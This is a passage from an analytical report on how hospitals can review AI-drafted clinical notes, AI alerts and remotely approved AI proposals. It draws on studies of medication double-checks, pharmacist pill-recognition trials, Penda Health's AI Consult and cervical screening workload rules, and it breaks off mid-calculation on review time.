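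Approval rates have a similar weakness, because they don't distinguish correct summaries from those whose errors the doctor missed. In a study by researchers at Imperial College London, 12 doctors assessed discharge summaries from 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones an LLM had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those by clinicians, and judged the AI summaries less likely to contain harmful errors or omissions. This is good evidence that the doctors preferred the AI summaries, but some of those summaries still contained incorrect information.

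Whether clinicians use or discard a draft can be more informative. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to 1,570 drafts and found an average of 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft they discarded. Clinicians were evidently rejecting many of the worst drafts. Failures to send a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. But clinicians used only 132 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be due to chance.

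To measure safety, a hospital has to compare three things: the raw draft, the signed version and the source. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses this comparison to classify clinicians' edits to discharge summaries, partly because an edit may be stylistic or introduce a new error. The comparison separates four results:

| Draft, judged against the source | Signed version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete | Correct | The clinician caught an error |
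| Wrong or incomplete | Still wrong or incomplete | An error escaped |
| Correct | Wrong or incomplete | The clinician introduced an error |
| Correct | Reworded but still correct | The edit was stylistic |

The escape rate is the share of draft errors that remain in the signed version. In the paediatric trial it was 16 out of 22 (73%) for wrong expansions and 4 out of 22 (18%) for unsupported additions. Comparing only the drafts and the signed versions would have revealed the 24 corrections but not the 20 errors that escaped.

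For an ambient scribe, the source is the recording or transcript, and most systems discard both shortly after producing the note, according to Topaz. A hospital that wants to audit its scribe must arrange to keep a sample of recordings or transcripts, with patients' consent and a deletion date. It should also use the same written definition of an error in every audit. Otherwise, a change in the escape rate may reflect only a stricter or more lenient auditor.

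### Ways to improve the review

The obvious ways to improve the review are to add source links, require certain checks, bring in a second reviewer or ask the patient. Each addresses different errors, and there is little direct evidence for any of them:

| Safeguard | Errors it is most likely to catch | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Links from statements to the source | Inventions and misreadings | Small user study outside medicine |
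| Software that flags missing content | Omissions | Preliminary study with three clinicians |
| Required checks of drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up | Errors in those items | Audits show the need, but these studies did not test the checks |
| A second human reviewer | Errors the first reviewer overlooks | These studies did not test it on AI drafts |
| Patient review | Errors about the patient's history or wishes | Reports of errors that patients found, but no catch rate |

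A source link lets the clinician open the passage behind a statement instead of searching the whole record. It should lead to the exact sentence, because a reader may take a general citation as proof without opening it, as *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes. Software can check that a quoted sentence exists in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the statement.

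*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested source passages with eight people checking AI answers about ordinary documents. They thought the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without useful passages, they often used keyword searches instead. The study measured how useful people found the passages, so it does not show how many errors clinicians would catch with them.

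Links from each statement to its source should help doctors catch errors like those missed in the paediatric trial. If the draft contains "mitral stenosis" and the link leads to "MS", the doctor can see that the expansion is a guess. The software should flag any statement for which it can find no source, such as a physical examination described in the note of a telephone call. Links cannot reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link.

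**Flags for missing content.** The clinicians in *CARE* also reviewed summaries with software that flagged source sentences the summary might have left out. Coverage of important omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, while review time per sentence stayed about the same. But the 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. All three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper.

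An LLM can also act as a second reviewer, but asking it whether anything is missing from a note does not work well. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If 180 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the UC Davis pilot, this version would catch about 66 of them, miss about 114, and wrongly flag about 51 complete notes. A hospital would also have to recalibrate it, because the settings from the experiment did not work for notes from commercial scribes.

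Errors in Fox and colleagues' audit clustered around allergies and medication, so it makes sense to check those items every time. Before signing, the clinician would check each drug, dose, allergy and follow-up appointment against the prescribing system or with the patient, and confirm each one separately. Requiring her to enter the dose of any new high-risk drug would make it harder to sign without looking than a single "medication checked" box, which she would probably come to tick automatically.

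Copying drug lists and appointments directly from the record, instead of letting an LLM rewrite them, would be safer still because it would prevent some of these errors. The scribes in the audit had no access to a patient record, and 31.3% of their notes contained an error. That share falls to 24.8% if we exclude errors where the scribe invented an identity or date that a record could have supplied.

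Few hospitals could pay for a second reviewer for every clinic note, so they would have to reserve second reviews for documents where an error could do serious harm before anyone noticed, such as a discharge summary with several drug changes. The second reviewer should have information that the first lacks or may have forgotten, as the bedside nurse did in the earlier example of newborns' discharge documents.

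**Patient review.** Patients can catch errors in notes because they were at the consultation and usually know which drugs they take and what the doctor told them to do next. A survey by Bell and colleagues (2020), cited in *MEDEC* (2024), found that one in five American patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those thought it was serious. The survey was not about AI notes, but the patient watchdog Healthwatch England has since collected reports of AI scribe errors that patients found. In one case, described in Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, a scan showed "null demyelination", or no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI recorded that the patient had this damage.

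Such reports cannot show how many errors patients miss. A patient who is frightened, unwell or reading in a second language may not notice that the summary leaves out a blood test. Patients also tend to see a document only after the clinician has signed it. Reading a summary aloud before the patient leaves would catch some errors, but a patient who receives dangerous advice in a portal message may follow it.

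Hospitals cannot assume that a regulator has tested these tools. Healthwatch found 27 AI scribes in use in the NHS, and none were regulated as medical devices, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they take time, and saving time is the reason for using AI drafts. Saving time matters because documentation keeps clinicians at work late and away from patients, but it is uncertain how much time the drafts save. A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual documentation. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that the scribes reduced some measures of burnout, but had mixed effects on documentation time and produced clinically significant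 inaccuracies.

The time savings look even weaker for patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, edited nearly all the ones they used, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. In a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff would have more time to check the other drafts if the software wrote fewer unnecessary ones.

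A Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save, according to *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026). The researchers measured how closely AI replies matched what physicians would write, which is a reasonable guide to the editing required but doesn't directly measure time.

A rough calculation suggests that a doctor could check every AI-drafted note and still save time. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and would need seven minutes to write each note herself. Editing the drafts instead would save her 50 minutes a day. Spending one minute per patient checking drugs, allergies and follow-up would take 20 of those minutes, so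 she would still finish half an hour earlier.

If she instead skimmed each draft for one minute and signed it, she would save two hours. A hospital that measured only time would consider this the better result. Hospitals should therefore report the escape rate alongside the time saved, so managers can see whether the savings came from faster drafting or less checking.

Careful review can be worth the time. *For the record* also cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not carry over to LLM drafts, because speech-recognition errors often look odd in context, while LLM errors usually read smoothly.

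A hospital could also reduce the checking needed by asking the AI to draft less. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, had an LLM complete the plans in 20 eye-clinic notes and judged six unsafe. In one case the doctor had planned an operation to remove a tube, and the model suggested a return visit in six months. The researchers warn that such errors may be hard to spot in a large block of generated text. Preston and colleagues suggest that clinicians could keep writing the clinically significant judgements themselves.

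For an ordinary clinic visit, the AI scribe could draft the history while the doctor writes the diagnosis, drug changes and follow-up before she opens the draft. This might take her two minutes, but those parts of the note would contain her own judgement. The software could then flag any conflict between her plan and the recorded conversation, such as a blood test she promised the patient but forgot to put in the plan.

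## Separating proposal from approval in prescribing and consultations

Prescribing is one of the oldest examples of separation of duties in medicine. A pharmacist who checks a doctor's order can refuse to dispense the drug, and a nurse can refuse to give it, but the record of these checks shows how such a separation can fail.

### How a double check becomes a second signature

For high-risk drugs, and for many drugs on children's wards, hospitals also require a second nurse to check the dose. She can work out the dose independently from the prescription and the child's weight before she looks at the syringe. But the first nurse may instead hold up the syringe and ask her to confirm that it contains 5 ml. Researchers call this a primed check because the second nurse hears the answer before she checks the dose.

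Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often each kind of check happens. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
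| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses completed 93.5% of required double checks, but the checks made little detectable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses had double-checked (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for the rest, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses look harder when they ask for a check because something worries them. They may also have asked for one when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

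The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. The wider literature does not settle the question either. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double checking, one found no difference, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

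Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of paediatric units, found that nurses had come to use primed checking to satisfy a rule requiring two of them to sign. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Staff lacked the time and people for anything better, and some thought a second calculation pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also list interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse as obstacles, and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

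A hospital that requires a second signature because it is worried about its AI should expect the same result. Staff can sign without making a second judgement, and the record will look the same. It would be better to require fewer checks and ensure that each involves an independent judgement. For a high-risk infusion, the software could require the second nurse to enter her own calculated dose before it displays the first nurse's figure. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend defining an independent check, requiring it only in higher-risk situations, and providing enough staff to carry it out.

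### When AI helps the checker

In a pharmacy, someone fills a bottle, often with a robot's help, and a pharmacist checks the pills against the label, rejecting the bottle if they don't match. AI that recognises pills can provide an additional assessment at this point without changing who decides.

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 American pharmacists. Each checked images of 100 filled bottles with AI advice and 100 without. Half saw "black-box" advice, which showed whether the pills matched in features such as colour and imprint. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The model normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it often failed, so it gave wrong advice on 18 of the 100 bottles.

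The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures without AI come from a separate set of images and are averages for all misfilled or all correctly filled bottles.

| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | Black-box AI | AI showing its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
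| Correct, AI advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct advice helped pharmacists find misfilled bottles, which is the purpose of the check. Wrong advice to reject a correctly filled bottle misled them fairly often. Following it wastes time on another check but doesn't harm the patient.

The dangerous mistake is to accept the wrong drug because the AI approved it. Lester and colleagues have very little evidence for their conclusion that showing the AI's uncertainty protects against this. Only two of the 100 bottles were misfilled but approved by the AI, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions. The group that saw the uncertainty display got 25 right and the group that didn't got 23 right, so the conclusion rests on a difference of two decisions.

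As in the trials of diagnostic advice, errors were much more common than in practice. Nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong, whereas Lester and colleagues cite an estimate that dispensing errors affect about 1.5% of prescriptions.

Still, this checker is in a strong position because she has the bottle and the reference image in front of her. She can test the AI's advice against them in seconds, and nothing leaves the pharmacy until she accepts it. But the images can show only that the bottle contains the right drug, not that the drug is right for the patient. To check that, she would have to consult the record, ask the patient at the counter or phone the prescriber.

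The AI can also withhold its advice until the clinician has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Each pharmacist did one set of trials with the advice on the screen from the start, and another in which the AI showed advice only if its prediction differed from the pharmacist's decision, with a prompt to confirm or change that decision. After every bottle, the pharmacists rated their trust in the AI out of 100 and were told whether the AI had been right. A correct AI prediction changed their trust by about 3 points on average, and an incorrect one by about 16.

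The researchers had again lowered the AI's accuracy, to about 79%, which made the interruptions exasperating. In about four-fifths of the 1,031 interruptions they analysed, the pharmacist was right and the AI was wrong. A more accurate model would reverse that. If the AI were right 98.5% of the time and pharmacists 91%, and their errors were unrelated, roughly six in seven interruptions would be justified. A pharmacy should work out what share of alerts would be justified before switching them on, because staff judge an otherwise silent assistant by its interruptions.

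The paper measures trust but not accuracy, so it cannot show which timing catches more misfilled bottles. Its counts for particular types of error also do not match its stated mix of cases, so comparisons between those error types are unreliable.

AI can help with the broader question of whether a prescription is appropriate. In Liu, Ding and colleagues' *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed 213 past prescriptions, of which senior colleagues had judged 62 inappropriate. The juniors found 34 of the 62 without help (55%) and 61 with an LLM's flags (98%). Their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

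The LLM had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions by itself, along with 15 acceptable ones. With its help, the pharmacists wrongly faulted only five acceptable prescriptions, so they must have dismissed at least ten of its false alarms. But because the LLM flagged every true error, the study could not test whether the pharmacists would have caught one that it missed. If they halved their time by reading the flags instead of the prescriptions, they probably would have missed it too. The review was also retrospective, whereas in live use it would have to happen before the patient collected the drug.

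### When AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician instead proposes the diagnosis and treatment, and a tool called AI Consult looks for mistakes. The clinician is usually a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then spent a year as a supervised intern.

The tool runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. It sends what she has written so far to an LLM (GPT-4o at the time of the study), which rates it green, yellow or red. Green shows a tick, yellow shows a bell that she can ignore, and red shows a pop-up that she must open and acknowledge before continuing. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, can trigger a red rating. After acknowledging the pop-up, she can still keep her original decision because the software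 cannot block a prescription, much like the safety net in German breast screening.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda took several attempts to get the timing of its AI check right. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so the patient might already have gone for the medicine when the alert appeared. Penda had to coach these clinicians to type during the visit. Slow responses caused similar trouble until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

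From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 of them:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
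| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. When errors are this common, even an imperfect check can help a lot. A hospital whose clinicians make fewer mistakes would benefit less and probably see a higher share of false alarms.

The raters judged what clinicians wrote down. Since the tool prompts clinicians to record missing details, some of the improvement may be in the notes more than in the care. The largest reduction was in history-taking, which fits this explanation. Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice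 actively caused harm, though such reports depend on someone noticing the harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that a model gives higher ratings to the kind of care recommended by another model from the same company. A hospital that used another AI to evaluate its AI reviewer might also overestimate the benefit.

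Clinicians could ignore the warnings, and at first many did. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, so it knew which alerts they would have seen. It then compared the two groups' "left in red" rates, the share of visits that ended with a red rating still in place. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. They had to acknowledge the pop-up, but doing so had become a formality and changed little.

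Penda's managers read the red alerts, judged most of them to be sound, and tried to persuade clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week. Managers told clinicians their own "left in red" rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The "left in red" rate fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The share of visits that drew a red rating also fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

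The ranking penalizes clinicians who correctly reject a bad alert, because the visit stays red and their score falls as though they had ignored a good one. The same LLM also generates both the alert and the assessment of whether the clinician has resolved it. Penda had reason to push for more compliance because its managers had checked the alerts first, but a hospital that copied the ranking without the checking would be praising its clinicians simply for agreeing with the LLM. A physician should regularly read a sample of the visits left in red and count how many of the refusals were right.

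AI Consult is also limited to what the clinician types, and coaching cannot change that. If she does not notice that a child is breathing fast and writes nothing about it, the software can at best point out that the breathing rate is missing. But she is still with the patient and can respond to an alert by asking another question or examining him again.

### When a physician approves from a distance

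In other designs, AI talks to the patient without a physician present and proposes what to do. A physician approves the proposal later, perhaps remotely.

Google's 2025 study of "guardrailed" AMIE, an experimental AI system for medical conversations, tested this separation with patient actors. AMIE took the history by text chat, but a rule prevented it from giving the patient any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote up the case for a primary care physician, with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The physician could edit or reject the proposal and remained accountable for the decision.

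The researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who took histories under the same rule. Across 60 scenarios, AMIE collected better histories and made better proposals, and the physicians who reviewed its work made better decisions. The comparison probably underrates the human clinicians, who do not normally work by text chat and are used to giving advice as they go.

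The ban on advice is important to the separation because a plan can be hard to withdraw once the patient has heard it, as happened at Penda. If AMIE obeys the ban, the patient has heard no plan, so the physician can reject the proposal without contradicting anyone.

Utah has gone further, though for a narrower task. In January 2026 the state announced a programme in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients who already take a drug for a chronic condition. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier ones, including painkillers and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Under the terms announced then, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew drugs in that class without a physician's approval.

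Reviewing the first 250 renewals can expose a bad system, but it cannot show that dangerous errors are rare. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 200 renewals on average, physicians who catch every mistake still have a 29% chance of finding none in the first 250. How well the reviews protect those 250 patients depends on whether the physician sees each request before the pharmacy does.

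Once the reviews end, the medication order still passes through a pharmacist, who can refuse to dispense. The pharmacist may well spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but is less likely to know that the patient mentioned fainting last week, or that nobody asked the patient about fainting.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the action? | What does the approver see? | Can the approver question the patient? |
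|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist with AI advice | The pharmacist | The bottle, the reference image and the advice | Not in the trials, but often at a pharmacy counter |
| AI Consult | The clinician; the software can only interrupt | The patient, the record and the alert | Yes, until the patient leaves |
| Guardrailed AMIE | The supervising physician | The AI's account of the case and its proposal | Only by arranging further contact |
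| Utah, while physicians review | The physician, if the review comes first | The case as the software has gathered it | Only by arranging further contact |
| Utah, after the threshold | The pharmacist, or the software if it refers the patient to a doctor | No physician approves the renewal | No physician is involved |

### The case for remote approval and the case against it

Remote approval could give many more people access to a doctor's judgement. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and reviewing an AI's write-up takes five, a physician could decide 12 cases an hour instead of three. Patients could also give their histories at night or from a village with no clinic. For someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets, a renewal today may be much safer than an appointment in three weeks. It is fair to compare remote approval with the care these patients would otherwise get, which may be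 a hurried visit or none.

Some evidence suggests that AI can prepare a case well. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a Chinese trial of a chatbot called PreA, with 2,069 patients in the analysis. Specialists who received its reports spent an average of 3.14 minutes with each patient, compared with 4.41 minutes without them, and patients who had used the chatbot rated communication more highly. These specialists still met their patients, so the trial supports using AI to prepare for a consultation but does not show that AI can replace one.

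The case against remote approval is that the physician works from information the AI has selected. Even a careful physician with plenty of time and full authority to refuse may approve a bad plan because she wasn't shown the fact that would have changed her mind. For new symptoms, the patient is the source of the data, so a physician who reads only the AI's account of him is not reviewing the case independently.

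The patient's account can go wrong in several places. Patients often don't mention what matters most until someone invites them to. In one feasibility study of AMIE that Sorin and Klang describe, two of the 114 patients who started a chat had concerns about pregnancy or mental health that differed from the complaint in their charts. Even when the patient does mention something, the summary may leave it out. In another study they cite, GPT-4 omitted clinically relevant information from its summaries of 47 out of 100 emergency department notes. A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and whose summary reads as though anxiety were the established cause, which would give the physician no reason to look for a heart problem.

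These failures need different remedies, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients have a second, serious problem. The AI's questions reveal it in 20 of them, and its summary includes it for 15. A physician who reads only the summary can act on at most 15 cases. If she reads the whole conversation, she can recover the other five, though reading it takes up some of the time she was meant to save. The problem never came up in the remaining ten conversations, so she would have to talk to those patients to find it.

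A better model would miss fewer problems, and human clinicians also miss them, especially when rushed. A nurse's history can mislead a supervising doctor in the same way, but the doctor can usually ask the nurse how the patient looked or look in on the patient herself. Remote approval removes these informal checks, so the service has to replace them.

At a minimum, the approver should be able to hold a plan while she messages or calls the patient with a question, and the rota should include time for this. She should read the history before the AI's diagnosis, for the same reason that a radiologist should look at the scan before the AI's flag. Possibly urgent symptoms should go straight to staff, since a patient with chest pain cannot wait for someone to open a queue. To find out what the AI fails to ask, the service could use a method that Sorin and Klang propose for research. Before the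 chat begins, someone asks a sample of patients a neutral question about what they would like to discuss, and later compares their answers with the conversation and the summary.

How much of this a service needs depends on where the decisive information is. For a stable patient renewing a blood pressure drug, the record already contains much of it, such as recent blood pressure readings and kidney tests. The approver can check those without relying on the AI's account, and a few fixed questions can cover most of the rest. For a new pain or unexplained tiredness, the record may contain almost nothing useful. A physician who cannot question that patient is approving the AI's interview as well as its plan, with no way to check the interview.

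## Setting workload, testing reviewers and writing the roles down

Physicians who approve AI plans remotely, radiologists who check an AI's flags and doctors who sign its drafts all work through queues in which most items are correct. The hospital has to decide how many items one person can review in a day, and then find out how many errors that person catches. Both depend on how well people spot errors when errors are rare.

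### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants looked for a target that appeared in only some displays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

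This may happen because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they also sometimes get so used to answering "absent" that they answer before they have looked properly.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a breast screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary queue of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single session of about three hours and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and each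 of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But nobody could run a cleaner comparison in a clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

AI errors can be just as rare. The haemorrhage detector in earlier sections misses a bleed in about four of every 1,000 scans that it clears. In breast screening, three or four of every 1,000 women have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A radiologist checking cleared scans for missed bleeds therefore has about as little to find as one reading screening mammograms.

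Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors when a model is more accurate. Suppose that reviewers of AI drafts miss errors at the rates in the laboratory experiment. If 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, the reviewer misses 16. If a new version gets only ten wrong, the reviewer misses three. Patients are much safer with the new version, but the reviewer now catches 70% of its errors instead of 84%, and a hospital that relied on the old catch rate would expect the reviewer to miss fewer than two.

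### Whether long queues make it worse

The idea that attention fades with time comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. Their radar signals were brief, whereas a scan or a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

The best evidence on long queues in medicine is more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers that readers found did not fall over up to 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per woman also fell from 74 seconds to 55.

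A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found that false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by about 5%. In both Norway and England, readers seem to have become less willing to recall women as they went on. In England this did no detectable harm, perhaps because readers there began the session by recalling women with only slight signs of cancer.

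The English readers set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, so they could stop when tired. The study supports giving reviewers the same freedom, but it does not show that a manager could safely give them 200 cases and a deadline. The readers were also looking for cancer rather than checking an AI's work, so a hospital will have to measure how workload affects its own reviewers.

### What cervical screening laboratories do

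American cervical screening laboratories have had to limit reviewers' work by law for decades. A screener examines each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, most smears are normal, and a missed abnormality can become cancer. The rules are in section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table gives the main ones, as they stood in the eCFR, the government's online edition, in August 2026, with a possible equivalent for AI:

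| Rule for smears | Equivalent for AI output |
|---|---|
| A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, counting every laboratory where she works | Each reviewer has a daily maximum that counts every AI tool she reviews |
| A screener with fewer hours gets proportionally fewer slides | The maximum falls when the reviewer has other duties |
| A supervisor sets each screener's own limit from her accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months | The department sets each reviewer's limit from her test results |
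| A second qualified person reviews at least 10% of negative cases before the laboratory reports them | A second clinician checks a sample of accepted outputs before they take effect |
| When a patient has a serious abnormality, the laboratory re-examines her negative slides from the past five years | When a patient turns out to have a bleed, the department re-examines earlier scans that the AI cleared |

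The regulation also states that the 100-slide limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". That sentence is worth copying because a manager with a backlog may treat a maximum as a quota.

A screener who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Regulators disagree on whether this is enough. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) limits screeners to 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each, although a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the general limit to 100.

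Roberson (2012), in a public comment on the federal rules, pointed out that the limit of 100 slides a day dates from before automated screening. With some newer systems, software selects parts of a slide, and the screener reviews the whole slide only if she sees something abnormal in those parts. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that regulators and the College of American Pathologists agreed to count a partial review as half a slide, and a partial review followed by a full one as one and a half. If a fifth of slides need both, the average slide counts as 0.7, and a screener could examine about 142 a day.

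A hospital can count AI output in the same way. A draft that the clinician accepts after checking it against the record might count as one unit, and a draft she has to rewrite as three. The hospital should set these weights by timing real reviews, since an AI tool that saves time on easy cases can leave a reviewer with a day of hard ones. New York also requires laboratories to reassess screeners who use a semi-automated device at least every three months in their first year with it, twice as often as other screeners. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to any clinician who starts reviewing AI output.

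### Whether rescreening worked

Rescreening was a poor way to measure how many abnormal slides screeners missed. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most American laboratories using it estimated their sensitivity at well above 95%, whereas large blinded studies found it to be around 80%. The laboratories' estimates were too high because second reviewers also missed abnormal slides. Earlier research found that they caught only 30% of the slides missed at first screening when the mildest abnormalities counted, and none of the more serious ones.

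An invented example shows how this misleads a laboratory. Suppose a screener receives 100 abnormal slides, finds 80 and misses 20. A second reviewer who rescreens all her negatives and catches 30% of the misses finds six. The laboratory then believes there were 86 abnormal slides and that she found 93% of them. Under the 10% rule, only about two of the 20 missed slides would be in the sample, and the second reviewer would probably find one or none. However good he is, a 10% sample cannot protect many patients, because he never sees the other 90% of the negatives.

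Rescreeners work under conditions that make errors easy to miss, because they know that a colleague has already called every slide negative and almost all of the slides are. Gill (2012), in another public comment on the rules, cited a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. Those 33 screeners may have been excellent, but the laboratory could not know this without knowing how reliably its rescreeners caught errors.

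British laboratories instead gave every negative slide a second look lasting about a minute, after research suggested that this prevented as many missed abnormalities as rescreening 10% of them at normal speed (Castanon, 2020, *Technological advances*). At least two laboratories in Wales also added slides with known abnormalities to see whether the quick review found them.

A laboratory in Montreal reversed the order by having a colleague look at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds before the main screener examined it. The main screener did not know the colleague's answer. The laboratory could then check how many of the abnormal slides found by the main screener the quick review had also caught. If it had caught half of these, the laboratory could assume that it had also caught about half of those the main screener missed, and double that number to estimate the total missed. This estimate is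 still too low if both people overlook the same difficult slides.

Renshaw and colleagues used this method on 51,792 smears. The laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, but individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some screeners had examined only a few hundred slides, so chance probably explains part of the range. The range is still wide enough to matter to patients, and the laboratory's average does not show it.

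These studies are about second reviews, so a hospital cannot use them to determine how many AI outputs a person can safely review in a day. They do show that a hospital needs to test its second reviewers as well as its first.

### Putting review on the rota

Suppose that a clinic's AI drafts 60 replies a day and that checking one takes two minutes. Review then takes

60 × 2 = 120 minutes,

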